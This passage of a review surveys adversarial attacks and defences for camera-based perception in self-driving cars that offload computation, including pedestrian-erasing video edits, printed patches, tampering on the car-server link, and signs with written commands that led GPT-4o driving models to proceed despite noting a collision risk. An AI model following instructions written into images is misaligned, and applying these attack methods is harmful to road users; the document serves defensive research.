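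In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to end-to-end driving models. They calculated one perturbation for all the frames of a driving clip and aimed it at both steering and speed. Across three models, average steering error ranged from 3.5 to 29 degrees and average speed error from 11 to 22 km/h. This was a white-box attack on stored video, and the attacker had the whole clip in advance, so it doesn't show that the perturbation would work on a road the attacker had never filmed, or that a moving car would fail to recover.

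Another solution is to train a second neural network, called a generator, that produces a new perturbation for each frame in a single pass. Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris tested this in simulation in *Learning Image Attacks toward Vision Guided Autonomous Vehicles* (2021). Their follow-up, *Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial Image Perturbations against Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), added a component that decides when an attack is likely to work. In both papers, the attacker is malware with access to the camera stream.

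In the follow-up, frame-by-frame optimisation took about a second to produce each perturbation. In a simulated car-following task, it led to collisions in 30% of runs, compared with 76% for the generator with the timing component. The advantage nearly disappeared in traffic, where the victim car tracked several vehicles from frame to frame and 10% of attacked runs ended in a collision, compared with 6% of runs without an attack.

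### Erasing pedestrians from the stream

An attacker with access to the video can also paint over a pedestrian. Hasan, Salek and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems*, published a method for this in August 2026. It works in four stages:

1. A detector finds the pedestrians in the current frame and draws a box around each.
2. For each box, the software searches backwards for the latest frame in which no detected person overlapped that spot.
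3. It copies the empty background from that frame over the pedestrian and blends the edges, choosing the width of blending that leaves the faintest seam.
4. It does this for every box and passes on the rebuilt frame.

The team took 191 test frames at two-second intervals from 28 videos of a junction in Clemson, South Carolina. They tried two detectors, YOLO26 and Faster R-CNN, at two resolutions.

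| Detector and frame size | Fall in pedestrian detections | Frames with every pedestrian hidden |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO26, 1280 × 720 | 97.6% | 94.5% |
| YOLO26, 1920 × 1080 | 91.2% | 89.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, both sizes | about 87% | 71–75% |

The attack did worse on larger frames partly because the detector found more people in them, including some who stood where no earlier frame showed empty ground. The percentages in the last column exclude frames for which the software had no clean background at all. Three existing programs for detecting doctored images did little better than guessing.

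The attack took an average of 0.074 to 0.172 seconds per frame on an A100, the data-centre processor from the offloading experiments. At the fastest setting, it could handle about 13 frames a second, so it would fall behind a 30-frame-per-second stream unless the attacker dropped frames. An intruder might find such a processor on a server, but probably not in a car or a roadside cabinet.

The result does not apply directly to a moving car. The software copies background from the same position in an earlier frame, which works only if the camera stays still, as these roadside cameras did. A car would meet that condition while waiting at a crossing. The experiment also seems to have used the same detector to find the pedestrians and to check whether they were gone. A victim with a better detector would still see anyone the attacker's detector missed.

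### Changing the scene instead of the data

All the attacks described so far require access to the image data. An attacker without that access can use a patch, a printed pattern that still works when distance, angle and light change. The patch can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes, since no perturbation budget applies.

In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) printed patterns on clothing to hide the wearer from roadside cameras. They optimised the pattern on simulated people in many poses, and over runs of eight consecutive frames to keep the detector from recovering between frames. In real-world tests, with cameras three to five metres up, the clothing hid its wearer 74.8% of the time and lowered the detector's average confidence from 84% to 39%. ByteTrack, which relies on a detector to follow people from frame to frame, lost them 89% of the time, up from 8% without the pattern.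 SiamRPN++, another tracker, compares image regions directly and was almost unaffected.

Tests on commercial cars have had mixed results. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs, designed without access to the car's model, consistently fooled its sign reader in real driving. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) covers a wider range of commercial systems and reports that some attacks worked every time against particular functions, but most did much worse than laboratory results had suggested. A likely reason is that many commercial systems store the locations of signs they have detected. If so, an attacker who wants to hide a sign must fool the car from the moment the sign comes into view.

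Projectors let attackers work without leaving anything behind. *NetFlick* (2023) cites a 2021 attack by Lovisotto and colleagues that projected calculated patterns onto real objects. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) reports that projected phantom objects caused large steering errors in small robot cars.

### Whether compression removes the perturbation

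A car that offloads its camera images usually compresses them first, which discards fine detail. Since perturbations consist largely of fine detail, compression might remove them, but only if the attacker adds them before the car compresses the image. Al Islam and El-Wakeel's robot car sent JPEG images, but they added the perturbation on the server, so they did not test whether compression would remove it.

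*A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that JPEG compression often reversed the effect of small FGSM perturbations on classifiers, but not that of larger ones. Compression may help detectors less. In *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization* (2018), a detector under attack found only 0.5% of faces. Compressing the images at a typical JPEG quality of 75 raised this to 5%, and very heavy compression restored most of the detections.

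However, heavy compression impairs object detection even without an attack. In earlier experiments summarised in *Impact of Video Compression on the Performance of Object Detection Systems* (2022), detection performance dropped noticeably at JPEG qualities below 15. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports the same trade-off for software that recognises AI-made pictures. Light compression, at quality 90, weakened the attack slightly, but with stronger compression the loss of image quality outweighed this benefit. Blurring had a similar effect, and resizing may too, since it also averages neighbouring pixels.

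Compression is therefore at best a weak and accidental defence. These attack tests used still pictures, while a car would normally send video, which compresses differently. In a system such as *TURBO*, the level of compression depends on the available bandwidth, so any protection would vary with reception. Attacks that remove a pedestrian from the video or use a large pattern printed on a coat don't rely on fine detail, so they should survive almost any compression that leaves the image usable.

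### Hidden models and shared models

Offloading makes white-box attacks harder. Someone who buys a car can take its computer apart and may extract the on-board model, whereas a remote model's parameters stay on the server. Without those parameters, an attacker who develops an attack on a substitute model depends on transfer, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool others.

Measured transfer rates vary widely. The table combines results from Huang and colleagues with those from *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024), which altered pixels, and *SwitchPatch* (2025), which tested patches.

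| Source | Model used to build the attack | Model attacked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks* | YOLOv8x | Faster R-CNN | 80% |
| *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks* | YOLOv8x | RetinaNet | 84% |
| Huang and colleagues | YOLOv5 | YOLOv2 | 87% |
| Huang and colleagues | YOLO versions | Faster R-CNN | 4–30% |
| *SwitchPatch* | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | 50% |
| *SwitchPatch* | YOLOv3 | EfficientDet | 26% |

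The two patch studies suggest that attacks transfer best between related designs, but the evidence is less consistent than it looks in the table. Elsewhere in the same paper, Huang and colleagues report a success rate of 77–79% against Faster R-CNN for a pattern built on YOLOv2, which is hard to reconcile with their range of 4–30%. The YOLOv2 pattern also did much worse against YOLOv12, the newest related model they tried, which found 92% of the people wearing it, compared with 64% for YOLOv8.

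*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) makes a larger comparison in another field, testing each attack on 3,540 pairings of 60 detectors of faked images. Attacks transferred better between models that shared a basic network design or training data. According to the paper, a low success rate with one substitute model can hide a weakness that another would expose, so secrecy alone does not make a model robust.

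This matters for offloading because the remote detectors in Schafhalter and colleagues' experiments, including EfficientDet and DETR, are published designs. An operator who adapts a public model gives attackers a good substitute to practise on. An attacker who owns a car that uses the service may also be able to test patterns on it and observe the results.

With a shared server model, a pattern that misleads the detector on one car's images may also mislead it on every other car's. The same detector would process a doctored roadside sign each time a customer's car drove past. The evidence for this is indirect because the experiments above compared models rather than fleets. Each car would also approach the sign from its own angle and distance. Cars that run identical software on board share weaknesses too, so offloading adds most to the risk when one server handles several types of vehicle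 that would otherwise run different detectors. However, an operator who discovers the attack can replace the server's model for all of them at once.

### Signs that vision-language models obey

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and responds in text. Some experimental driving systems use one to decide what the car should do. Because these models can read text in images, an attacker can put a written instruction in the image.

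In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed such signs without access to the models' parameters. A language model suggested phrases, the team showed them to the target model, and the results guided the next suggestions. A search program then chose the best combination of phrase and colours. The team tested OpenAI's proprietary GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, a smaller model with downloadable parameters. The table shows how often each model chose the action the attacker wanted.

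| Test | GPT-4o without sign | GPT-4o with sign | InternVL without sign | InternVL with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving images not used to design the sign | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL often chose the wrong action even when no sign was present, so the attack raised that rate by only 18 percentage points on the driving images. GPT-4o was much more vulnerable, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its being better at reading text. In one case it identified that moving forward could cause a collision but still chose to proceed because a sign on the obstacle read "PROCEED ONWARD". The robot-car figures are based on the models' answers to photographs taken under varied conditions, not on crashes.

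Patterns without readable words also mislead these models, though perhaps less reliably. *PhysPatch* (2025) reports a 35% success rate against GPT-4o for a printable patch with a speed-limit sign as its target. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Kong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses camouflage textures to make several models give wrong driving commands.

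At least some of these tests almost certainly used a remote model, because OpenAI offers GPT-4o only as an online service. InternVL could have run on a local computer. Neither set of results measures how much the network adds to the danger, since a misleading sign would work the same way on a model inside the car. The attacks are relevant to offloading because large models that reason in words are among the hardest to run on board, so a car that uses one is more likely to depend on a server. Compression would offer little protection, because any image clear enough for the model to read ordinary road signs would also be clear enough for it to read the attacker's.

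## Training and filtering to make the detector harder to fool

An operator can make a detector harder to fool by retraining it, or by cleaning and checking images before relying on its answer. Most of the research on these defences, like the research on attacks, comes from outside driving. Only 33 of the 115 defence papers in the review by Lopez Pellicer and colleagues dealt with autonomous systems.

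### Training on the worst case

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while they train it, and teach it the right answers for the altered images. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, express this as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ].

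In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the change δ within the budget that raises the loss J most. In the outer minimization, the developer adjusts the parameters θ to keep the loss low even on the altered images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training usually alternates between a few steps of PGD and one update of the parameters.

The linear example above shows why adversarial training can reduce accuracy on unaltered images. The worst perturbation in that example lowers the score by ε·Σ|wᵢ|, so training against it pushes the weights towards zero. Halving the weights would cut the attacker's effect from 0.49 to 0.25. But the small weights also carry information about real pedestrians, and the model loses some of it as they shrink. Deep detectors probably face a similar trade-off, although researchers disagree about how much of it is unavoidable.

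Solving the inner problem also takes computing time, because ten steps of PGD add ten passes through the network for every update. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this by using each pass both to improve the attack and to improve the model. Training a Faster R-CNN detector this way took 44 hours on eight graphics cards. After training, the model runs as fast as before.

Li and colleagues trained a detector against small visible patches combined with faint noise over the whole image. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) tested an older method that uses noise alone. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) tested RobustDet, a related method that also changes the network's layers. The table shows average precision in percent, before and after the defence. The papers use different rules to score boxes, so only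 the changes within a row are comparable.

| Source | Test | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lébé and colleagues | Everyday photographs, hiding attack | 78.7 → 64.1 | 0.9 → 33.1 |
| Li and colleagues | Photographs of people, patch | 96.2 → 95.4 | 37.3 → 77.6 |
| Li and colleagues | Simulated people in patterned clothes | 86.4 → 92.5 | 0.2 → 60.2 |
| Chen, Monteuuis and Petit | Driving images, PGD | 30.2 → 19.8 | 0.2 → 6.2 |

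The driving result is the worst of the four. RobustDet cut the detector's accuracy by a third, and the detector still missed most objects under attack, though Chen, Monteuuis and Petit say better tuning might help. Li and colleagues' detector lost almost no accuracy on unaltered photographs and gained some on simulated ones. They started from a network that others had trained adversarially on a very large image collection, which may explain part of the gain.

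### Attacks that the training left out

Adversarial training does not guarantee protection, and its benefit depends on which attacks the developers train on. When Li and colleagues trained on patches alone, their detector scored 1.6% against the patterned clothes. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that training on one attack can even make a detector more vulnerable to another. Their stop-sign detector's score on images altered with FGSM fell from 73% to 41% after training on a sticker-like pattern.

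They also tested the model that OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, uses to estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead. When that vehicle was less than 20 metres away, an attack made it seem 34 metres farther away than it was. Retraining the model on a mixture of attacks cut the error to 6 metres. However, when the images contained random noise, the retrained model underestimated the distance to vehicles 60 to 80 metres away by about 43 metres. Its errors at that range were under 2 metres for every deliberate attack, so the 43-metre error may be a quirk of one test.

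An attacker can also adapt to the retrained model. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) describes several rounds of training a patch, hardening a YOLOv10 detector against it and then training a new patch. Patches from later rounds also worked better against other detectors, and the paper concludes that adversarial training alone is not enough. In *SABER* (2025), a simulated object designed against an ordinary 3D driving detector still badly misled a hardened version. However, that hardening was light, consisting of two further rounds of training in which altered images made up 10% of the data.

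Lébé and colleagues tried to avoid dependence on particular attacks by limiting how sharply the network can react to any change. Their layers satisfy

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ L·‖δ‖,

where ‖δ‖ is the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of its squares) and L is a fixed constant. On KITTI, a collection of driving images, the attack on the detector's class scores reduced an ordinary detector from 79.8% to 22.9%. The constrained version fell from 76.8% to 65.3%. Training took twice as long, but detection took no longer.

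The attack in that test was very weak. Its budget of 1, spread evenly over a 1024 × 1024-pixel image, would change each colour value by about 0.14 on the 0-to-255 scale, compared with about 10 in the robot-car experiment. The result is encouraging for driving images, but it doesn't show that the detector would withstand the attacks that disabled YOLOv8 in that experiment.

### Cleaning the image first

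Filters try to remove the perturbation from the input without changing the model. Chen, Wang and colleagues tried median blurring, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood; randomisation, which resizes or pads the image unpredictably; and rounding the colour values. These simple filters took about 20 ms per frame.

Blurring raised the stop-sign score from 73% to 85% under FGSM, but only reduced the distance error from 34 metres to 26. Randomisation cut that error to 5 metres, but at long range it made vehicles seem more than 20 metres closer than they were, which could make a car brake unnecessarily.

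A generative model such as an autoencoder can instead compress the image into a compact code and reconstruct it, ideally without the perturbation. In *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025), patterned noise lowered a detector's score from 0.289 to 0.164, and the autoencoder raised it only to 0.170.

Diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into realistic pictures, did much better. Chen, Wang and colleagues used a version that alternates between removing noise and pulling the result back towards the received image. It raised the stop-sign score under FGSM to 98% and cut the distance error to 5 metres, but it took one to two seconds per image, which they call "an unacceptable overhead".

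These results describe attackers who did not design their perturbations to get past the filter. An attacker who knows about the filter can include it in the gradient calculation to search for a perturbation that still works after filtering. If the filter rounds values, the attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation in that calculation. If the filter is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

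Li and colleagues ran such adapted attacks on ten defences that filter images, smooth the network's internal values or search for patches. Against a printed patch, the best defence raised the detector's score from 37% to 64%, and one lowered it to 19%. Against patterned clothing, none scored above 6%. Their adversarially trained detector scored between 56% and 78% in the same tests, even though the attackers had full access to it. This is the strongest evidence for preferring training to filtering, at least for detecting people.

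### Raising an alarm

Another option is to accept that an attack may fool the model and try to notice when it does. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit run two models on the same image. One draws boxes around objects and the other traces their outlines. A pair of results matches if the positions overlap and the labels agree. The consistency score is

C = 2 × matches / (boxes + outlines).

Ten boxes and eight outlines with six matches give 12/18, or 0.67. An image that scores below a chosen threshold counts as altered.

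The test used 1,000 driving images, each attacked with 40 steps of PGD and a budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. For the best pairs of models, an altered image scored lower than an unaltered one in 99.9% of comparisons. The models in these pairs shared the same kind of backbone, the part of the network that extracts visual features. The attack transferred easily from one model to the other but caused different mistakes in each, so their results disagreed.

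An attacker who knows about the check can try to fool both models in the same way. The strongest adapted attack lowered the figure to 95%. Even small error rates matter because a camera produces many frames. At ten frames a second, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unaltered images would raise a false alarm about every ten seconds. Both models together handled 20 frames a second, or 50 ms per frame.

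An alarm does not recover the pedestrian the detector missed. The server can withhold its result, but the car then has to rely on its own detector, which may have received the same altered image.

### Proofs instead of tests

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits can change a particular result. Unlike the other defences, it keeps its guarantee even when the attacker knows exactly how it works. The guarantee does not extend beyond those limits to a larger patch or a different kind of attack.

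Detectors are harder to certify than classifiers because a proof has to cover each box's position, its label, and the step that discards overlapping boxes. Lébé and colleagues did not constrain the part of their network that positions the boxes, and they offer no certificate. According to Li and colleagues, certified methods run slowly and work only for very small perturbations.

Some methods, such as DetectorGuard, focus on patches that hide objects. DetectorGuard compares a detector's boxes with a more robust check of where objects seem to be, and raises an alarm if an object has no box. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that DetectorGuard reduces accuracy on unaltered images, including KITTI images, by less than 1%. Its proof of robustness applies only to objects that it can certify.

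ObjectSeeker runs the detector repeatedly, masking a different part of the image each time, so that some runs exclude the adversarial patch. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that this takes 96.6 times as much computation as running the detector once.

### Fitting a defence into the deadline

Running a defence on the server leaves less time for the network. The car in San Francisco has a 500 ms deadline, and the remote model takes 118 ms, which leaves 382 ms for the network. A 100 ms filter would delay the answer's arrival from 454 ms to 554 ms, past the deadline, and the car would discard it.

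The table shows the same calculation for measured defences. Chen, Wang and colleagues timed the simple filters and the diffusion model. The other added times come from the ratios and frame rates that Wu and colleagues report for a small on-board computer, where one detector pass takes about 15 ms.

| Defence | Time added | Left for the network | Replies on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | none | 382 ms | 90–99% |
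| Simple filter | 20 ms | 362 ms | 90–99% |
| Finding and repainting patches | 69 ms | 313 ms | 50–90% |
| JPEG compression as a filter | 85 ms | 297 ms | 50–90% |
| Ten varied detectors | 170 ms | 212 ms | 50–90% |
| Diffusion model | 1–2 s | none | none |
| ObjectSeeker | 1.4 s | none | none |

A data-centre processor would shorten several of these times. JPEG compression, whatever protection it gives, adds no further delay for a car that already sends JPEG images. But under *TURBO*'s 150 ms deadline, most of the San Francisco replies would be late even without a defence.

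Wu and colleagues reduce computation by running their defense only when there are signs of an attack. Their software follows each object from frame to frame. If an object vanishes abruptly and stays missing for more than three frames, the software runs as many as ten varied detectors, stopping as soon as one finds the object again. Processing a frame takes about 15 ms without an attack and 72 ms on average during one. The method cannot help with an object that the main detector never found.

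### What a server offers the defender

The cloud's clearest advantage is spare computing power. Ten detectors that run one after another on a car's computer could run in parallel in a data centre, in little more time than one. The operator would have to pay for the extra processors for every car on the road.

Running several models helps only if they fail differently. In tests by Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, an attack on one detector cut the score of another with the same backbone from 28.7 to 2.2, while a detector with a different type of backbone fell only from 31.8 to 17.0.

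Wu and colleagues use software that randomly generates slightly different detectors for every frame and shuffles the image's pixels differently for each one. Even an attacker who knows the whole design does not know which detectors will process the next frame. In a test with altered stop signs, this method cut the attack's success rate from 73% to 20%. It also lowered the score on unaltered images from 0.56 to 0.42, because the system accepted every detector's reports, including the false ones. A stricter rule for combining the reports recovered most of that loss.

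Random variation would also make it harder for an attacker to prepare one pattern that works on every car sharing a server, but a pattern that fools most of the variants would still affect the whole fleet.

Replacing the server's model updates every car at once, but the operator has to retrain it first. That would take about two days, judging by the 44 hours that Li and colleagues needed. Cars with on-board detectors can receive new models too. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a cloud that trains models and sends them to cars over the air, so the server's advantage is mainly speed. A hurried update is risky because training against one attack can weaken a detector against another, and replacing the server's model would spread that weakness to every car at once.

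None of the defence experiments described here used a vehicle that offloads its computation. Wu and colleagues came closest to real driving. They tested printed patches outdoors and a simulated car that had to stop at an altered sign, but their detector ran on board. Chen, Wang and colleagues used recorded driving video, and Chen, Monteuuis and Petit relied mainly on stored driving images. Li and colleagues added a few videos of people in patterned clothes to their image tests.

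Al Islam and El-Wakeel used a robot car that offloaded detection to a server, but they tested only attacks and ended by calling for more robust models. They added the perturbation on the server, so a filter on the car or at the point where images enter the server would have run too early to remove it. An adversarially trained detector might have resisted it.

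## Tampering with data between car and server

An attacker who can alter messages between the car and the server doesn't need access to either machine. The attack's success depends mainly on how the designer protected the messages, and much of the research on tampering assumes they are unprotected.

### A message out and back

For each frame, the car compresses the camera image or runs the first layers of a split model. It adds a frame number and a time stamp, then sends the result by radio to a base station. From there the message crosses the mobile operator's network, and usually the internet, to the server. The server returns a list of objects, a plan or a driving command by the same route. Anyone who controls a point on this route, such as a hacked router, may be able to alter or replace the messages that pass through it.

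An attacker who can alter images between the car and the server can erase a pedestrian or paste in a traffic light, without having to keep the change small. Kim, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Edge Network-Assisted Real-Time Object Detection Framework for Autonomous Driving*, warned of this danger in systems like their own. When reception is poor, their car keeps the parts of the image that probably contain objects and blanks out the rest, so an image in which an attacker had blanked out a pedestrian would look like the car's normal output. Kim, Ko and colleagues did not test such an attack and left the security protocol to future work.

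An attacker can mislead a server that tracks objects by changing only the time stamps on genuine images. If a vehicle moves 2 metres between two frames taken 0.1 seconds apart, its speed is 20 metres per second. If the attacker changes the time stamps so that they are 0.2 seconds apart, the server calculates 10 metres per second.

Changing the returned command is even simpler, because it requires no adversarial perturbation or knowledge of the neural network. In the robot-car experiment, the server sent back a speed and a turning rate. Al Islam and El-Wakeel's recording of the traffic shows readable JPEG data, so the link was unencrypted, and the server's reply is only 43 bytes long. An attacker on the link who reversed the turning rate would send the car the wrong way even though the detector had made no mistake. If the server returns a list of objects instead, deleting one entry has the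 same effect as hiding that object from the detector.

### What encryption and authentication prevent

Encryption makes a message unreadable to anyone without the key. On its own, it doesn't always prevent changes. Many ciphers combine the message m with a secret stream of bits k:

c = m ⊕ k,

where ⊕ flips each bit of m wherever k has a 1. The receiver applies k again to recover m. If an intermediary flips a chosen set of bits d on the way, the receiver gets

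(c ⊕ d) ⊕ k = m ⊕ d.

The intermediary can thus reverse the sign of a steering value without being able to read it, if they know its position in the message.

Message authentication lets the receiver detect tampering. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short tag from the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. An attacker without the key would have to guess the tag, which is typically 128 bits long. The method works equally well for images, blocks of features and commands, and it detects a one-bit change as reliably as a replaced image. Modern internet protocols combine encryption and authentication.

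A recorded message still carries a valid tag, however. An intermediary could record the car's view of an empty road and resend it to the server later, which is called a replay. To prevent this, the sender includes a sequence number in the part of the message that the tag protects, and the receiver rejects any message that repeats a number.

| What the intermediary does | What prevents or reveals it |
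|---|---|
| Reads images or features | Encryption |
| Alters an image, features, a time stamp or a command | Authentication tag |
| Sends an old message again | Sequence number protected by the tag |
| Holds a message back and delivers it late | Time stamp protected by the tag |
| Never delivers the message | Nothing prevents it; the car notices when the deadline passes |

The server's reply should also repeat the number of the frame it answers. Otherwise an intermediary could delay a genuine reply so that the car applies it to a later frame. With the frame number, the car can measure the reply's age on its own clock, from when it sent the frame, without trusting the server's clock.

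These protections take little time. A processor with built-in encryption instructions can typically encrypt and authenticate at least a gigabyte per second, so a 33 KB frame takes about 0.03 ms. The authentication tag and header add a few dozen bytes. Opening a connection takes longer because the two ends must agree on keys, which typically adds at least one round trip. That round trip would take a median of 68 ms in San Francisco, but the car can connect before it needs any answers from the server. Standard encryption appears to provide the short-delay security protocol that Kim and colleagues asked for.

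An intermediary can still withhold some of the replies without breaking any cryptography. A valid tag also shows only that the sender had the key, not that the sender is honest. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes experiments on a small self-driving car in which the attacker altered the files of its YOLOv8 detector. A car in that state would put a valid tag on whatever its altered software produced. One defence in those experiments detects changes by comparing a hash of each file with a stored value. A compromised server can likewise send false answers with valid tags. Al Islam and El-Wakeel ran their image attack on the server, so it belongs in this category even though their link was unprotected.

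### False images before encryption

The most detailed demonstration of an image swap took place inside a car, on the cable between the camera and the computer. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (Peri and Wool, 2024) assumes that a thief has hacked another device on the car's internal network and wants the car to stop safely so that the thief can steal it or its cargo. It also assumes that the camera and computer use no cryptography. Encrypting the link to a remote server would not stop this attack, because the images are swapped within the car's own network.

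One attack targeted an experimental Kia Niro whose camera sends video over a standard Ethernet protocol. The attack software could replace a whole frame, a horizontal stripe or a small patch with a stop sign or red light. An ordinary object detector recognised the false signs, but the experiment did not test whether the car would brake.

Their results also show why frame numbers and time stamps need a tag. A crude attack that repeatedly sent the same picture with invented time stamps set off several alarms, but an attacker who watches the real stream and copies its numbering can avoid the alarms that check the numbering. Checks on the picture itself caught whole false frames but did no better than guessing against small patches in a varied collection of driving videos.

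Peri and Wool then tried a defence that works with existing cameras. The computer asks the camera to change the width of each frame at random by a few pixels. A patch prepared for the wrong width smears diagonally and changes colour, so the detector no longer recognises the sign. With two possible widths, each false frame has a one-in-two chance of working. They estimate that stopping the car takes at least 2.58 seconds of continuous detection, or 52 frames at 20 frames a second. The expected wait for 52 successes in a row is about

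2⁵³ / 20 seconds ≈ 14 million years.

In tests on road recordings, the best attack showed the sign for 0.2 seconds and succeeded 0.2% of the time. The calculation assumes that the attacker cannot see the requested width or rebuild a frame quickly enough to match it. An authentication tag from the camera would need neither assumption, but the camera would have to support it.

### Small changes to features

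When a model is split between car and server, the car sends intermediate features instead of an image, and an attacker between them can alter those features. Zhang, Abdi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing*, studied how much harm this does. They assumed an insecure network on which the attacker can read and change the features unnoticed, so their attack would fail on an authenticated link.

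Their central result uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. Let X be the image, Y its correct label and T the features that the car computes from X. Processing an image cannot add information about its label, so I(Y;T) is never larger than I(X;Y). They define distortion as the information lost on the way from image to features:

D = I(X;Y) − I(Y;T).

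For the same information distortion D, an attack on the features does no more harm than an attack on the pixels, and usually does less. If the attacker alters the features, they retain I(X;Y) − D of information about the label. If the attacker instead alters the image to X′, the features computed from it retain I(X′;Y) − D. The second amount is never larger, because the altered image cannot contain more information about the label than the original.

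For example, suppose the original image holds 3 bits of information about its label, the altered image holds 2.6, and D is 0.5. The features keep 2.5 bits after a feature attack and 2.1 after an image attack. But D leaves out the 0.4 bits that the image attacker had already removed. The two attacks are equal only in the information lost between image and features, so much of the result comes from how D is defined.

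The experiments instead compare attacks with the same perturbation budget, ε. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a small network was 99.4% accurate without an attack. With ε = 0.05, PGD lowered its accuracy to 78.6% when applied to the image and 88.6% when applied to the features. With ε = 0.10, accuracy fell to 1.2% for the image attack and 20.6% for the feature attack.

They used 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, choosing only ones that the networks had classified correctly. All ten attacks they tried on one compressed network succeeded less often against features than against images. They report that features were 58% more robust on average across six networks. The next table shows how often PGD changed the answer when they split two of the networks at different depths.

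| Network | ε | Image | Early features | Middle features | Last features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.003 | 98.8% | 50.3% | 22.3% | 6.5% |
| VGG16 | 0.015 | 99.9% | 98.5% | 93.5% | 35.2% |
| ResNet152 | 0.003 | 88.1% | 65.5% | 43.1% | 1.6% |
| ResNet152 | 0.015 | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 7.3% |

Deeper splits resisted attacks better, as the theory predicts, because the same argument applies between any two layers. But early and middle splits lost nearly all their protection at ε = 0.015, a change of about 4 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Only the last features remained robust, and a car that computes those has already done most of the work that was meant to be offloaded.

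The comparison also depends on scale. Pixel values in these tests run from 0 to 1, while feature values have no fixed range. A change of 0.015 is a smaller disturbance to features that commonly reach 10 than to features that stay below 1, so part of the measured advantage may come from the difference in scale.

Sending fewer features saves bandwidth and, up to a point, makes attacks less successful. Zhang and colleagues reduced ResNet152's output to 12 channels at the point where the network is split, which lowered its accuracy only from 78.3% to 77.5% and made attacks less successful. With three channels, accuracy fell to 70.0% and most of the attacks they compared became more successful again.

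### Replacing the features altogether

A small limit on distortion makes sense for a picture that a person might look at, but nobody looks at features. Zhang and colleagues defend the limit as a starting point for studying the worst case, but an intermediary on an unprotected link has no reason to stay within it. It could discard the car's features and send a block recorded earlier on an empty road. Neither the theorem nor a deeper split helps against this attack, because the attacker can make the distortion as large as they want.

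Yousefi and Debroy (2026), in *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*, used an attack of this freer kind, which their group had published in 2025. The attacker first collects features from the link and trains an autoencoder to compress and rebuild them. The attacker then blends the compressed code z of the current block with a target code t:

z′ = (1 − ν)·z + ν·t.

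The autoencoder turns z′ into a new block of features, which goes to the server. With ν = 0 the attacker aims for no change, and with ν = 1 the attacker replaces the original completely with the target. The attacker doesn't need to know the model or where the designer split it.

The success rates are high but hard to interpret. At the earliest split of AlexNet, an older image classifier, the server misclassified 83% of the samples even with ν = 0, when the attacker had not blended in a target. The autoencoder's imperfect copies must have caused those errors, so a high error rate doesn't prove that the attacker can choose the server's answer.

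Yousefi and Debroy conclude that the attack works better at deeper splits, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found for small changes. Their VGG19 results only partly support this. With ν = 0.2, the success rate fell from 83% at layer 12 to 49% at layer 20, while the model's confidence rose from 42% to 83%. They report that with stronger blending, deep splits gave both high success and high confidence. Deep features are closer to the final decision, which probably makes it easier to construct a convincing false block. Splitting the model late gives protection against small changes, but designers shouldn't count on it against replacement.

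### Detecting altered features

The same paper, published in March 2026, proposes a detector that examines features before the server processes them. The detector uses its own autoencoder, trained on genuine features collected during a period without attacks. For each new block, it measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the block and how far the block's code is from the usual codes. Two more measurements describe the typical size and spread of the rebuilding errors. A classifier trained only on genuine examples then decides whether the four values look normal.

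The extra measurements help with noise. A simpler version wrongly flagged 0.4% of genuine blocks on a clean link and 30% on a noisy one. At ten frames a second, the 30% rate would mean three false alarms every second. The following results are for VGG19 with ν = 0.8. A score of 1 means the detector separates altered from genuine features perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing.

| Noise | Split after layer | Score |
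|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 20 | 0.82 |
| Severe | 12 | 1.00 |
| Severe | 16 | 1.00 |
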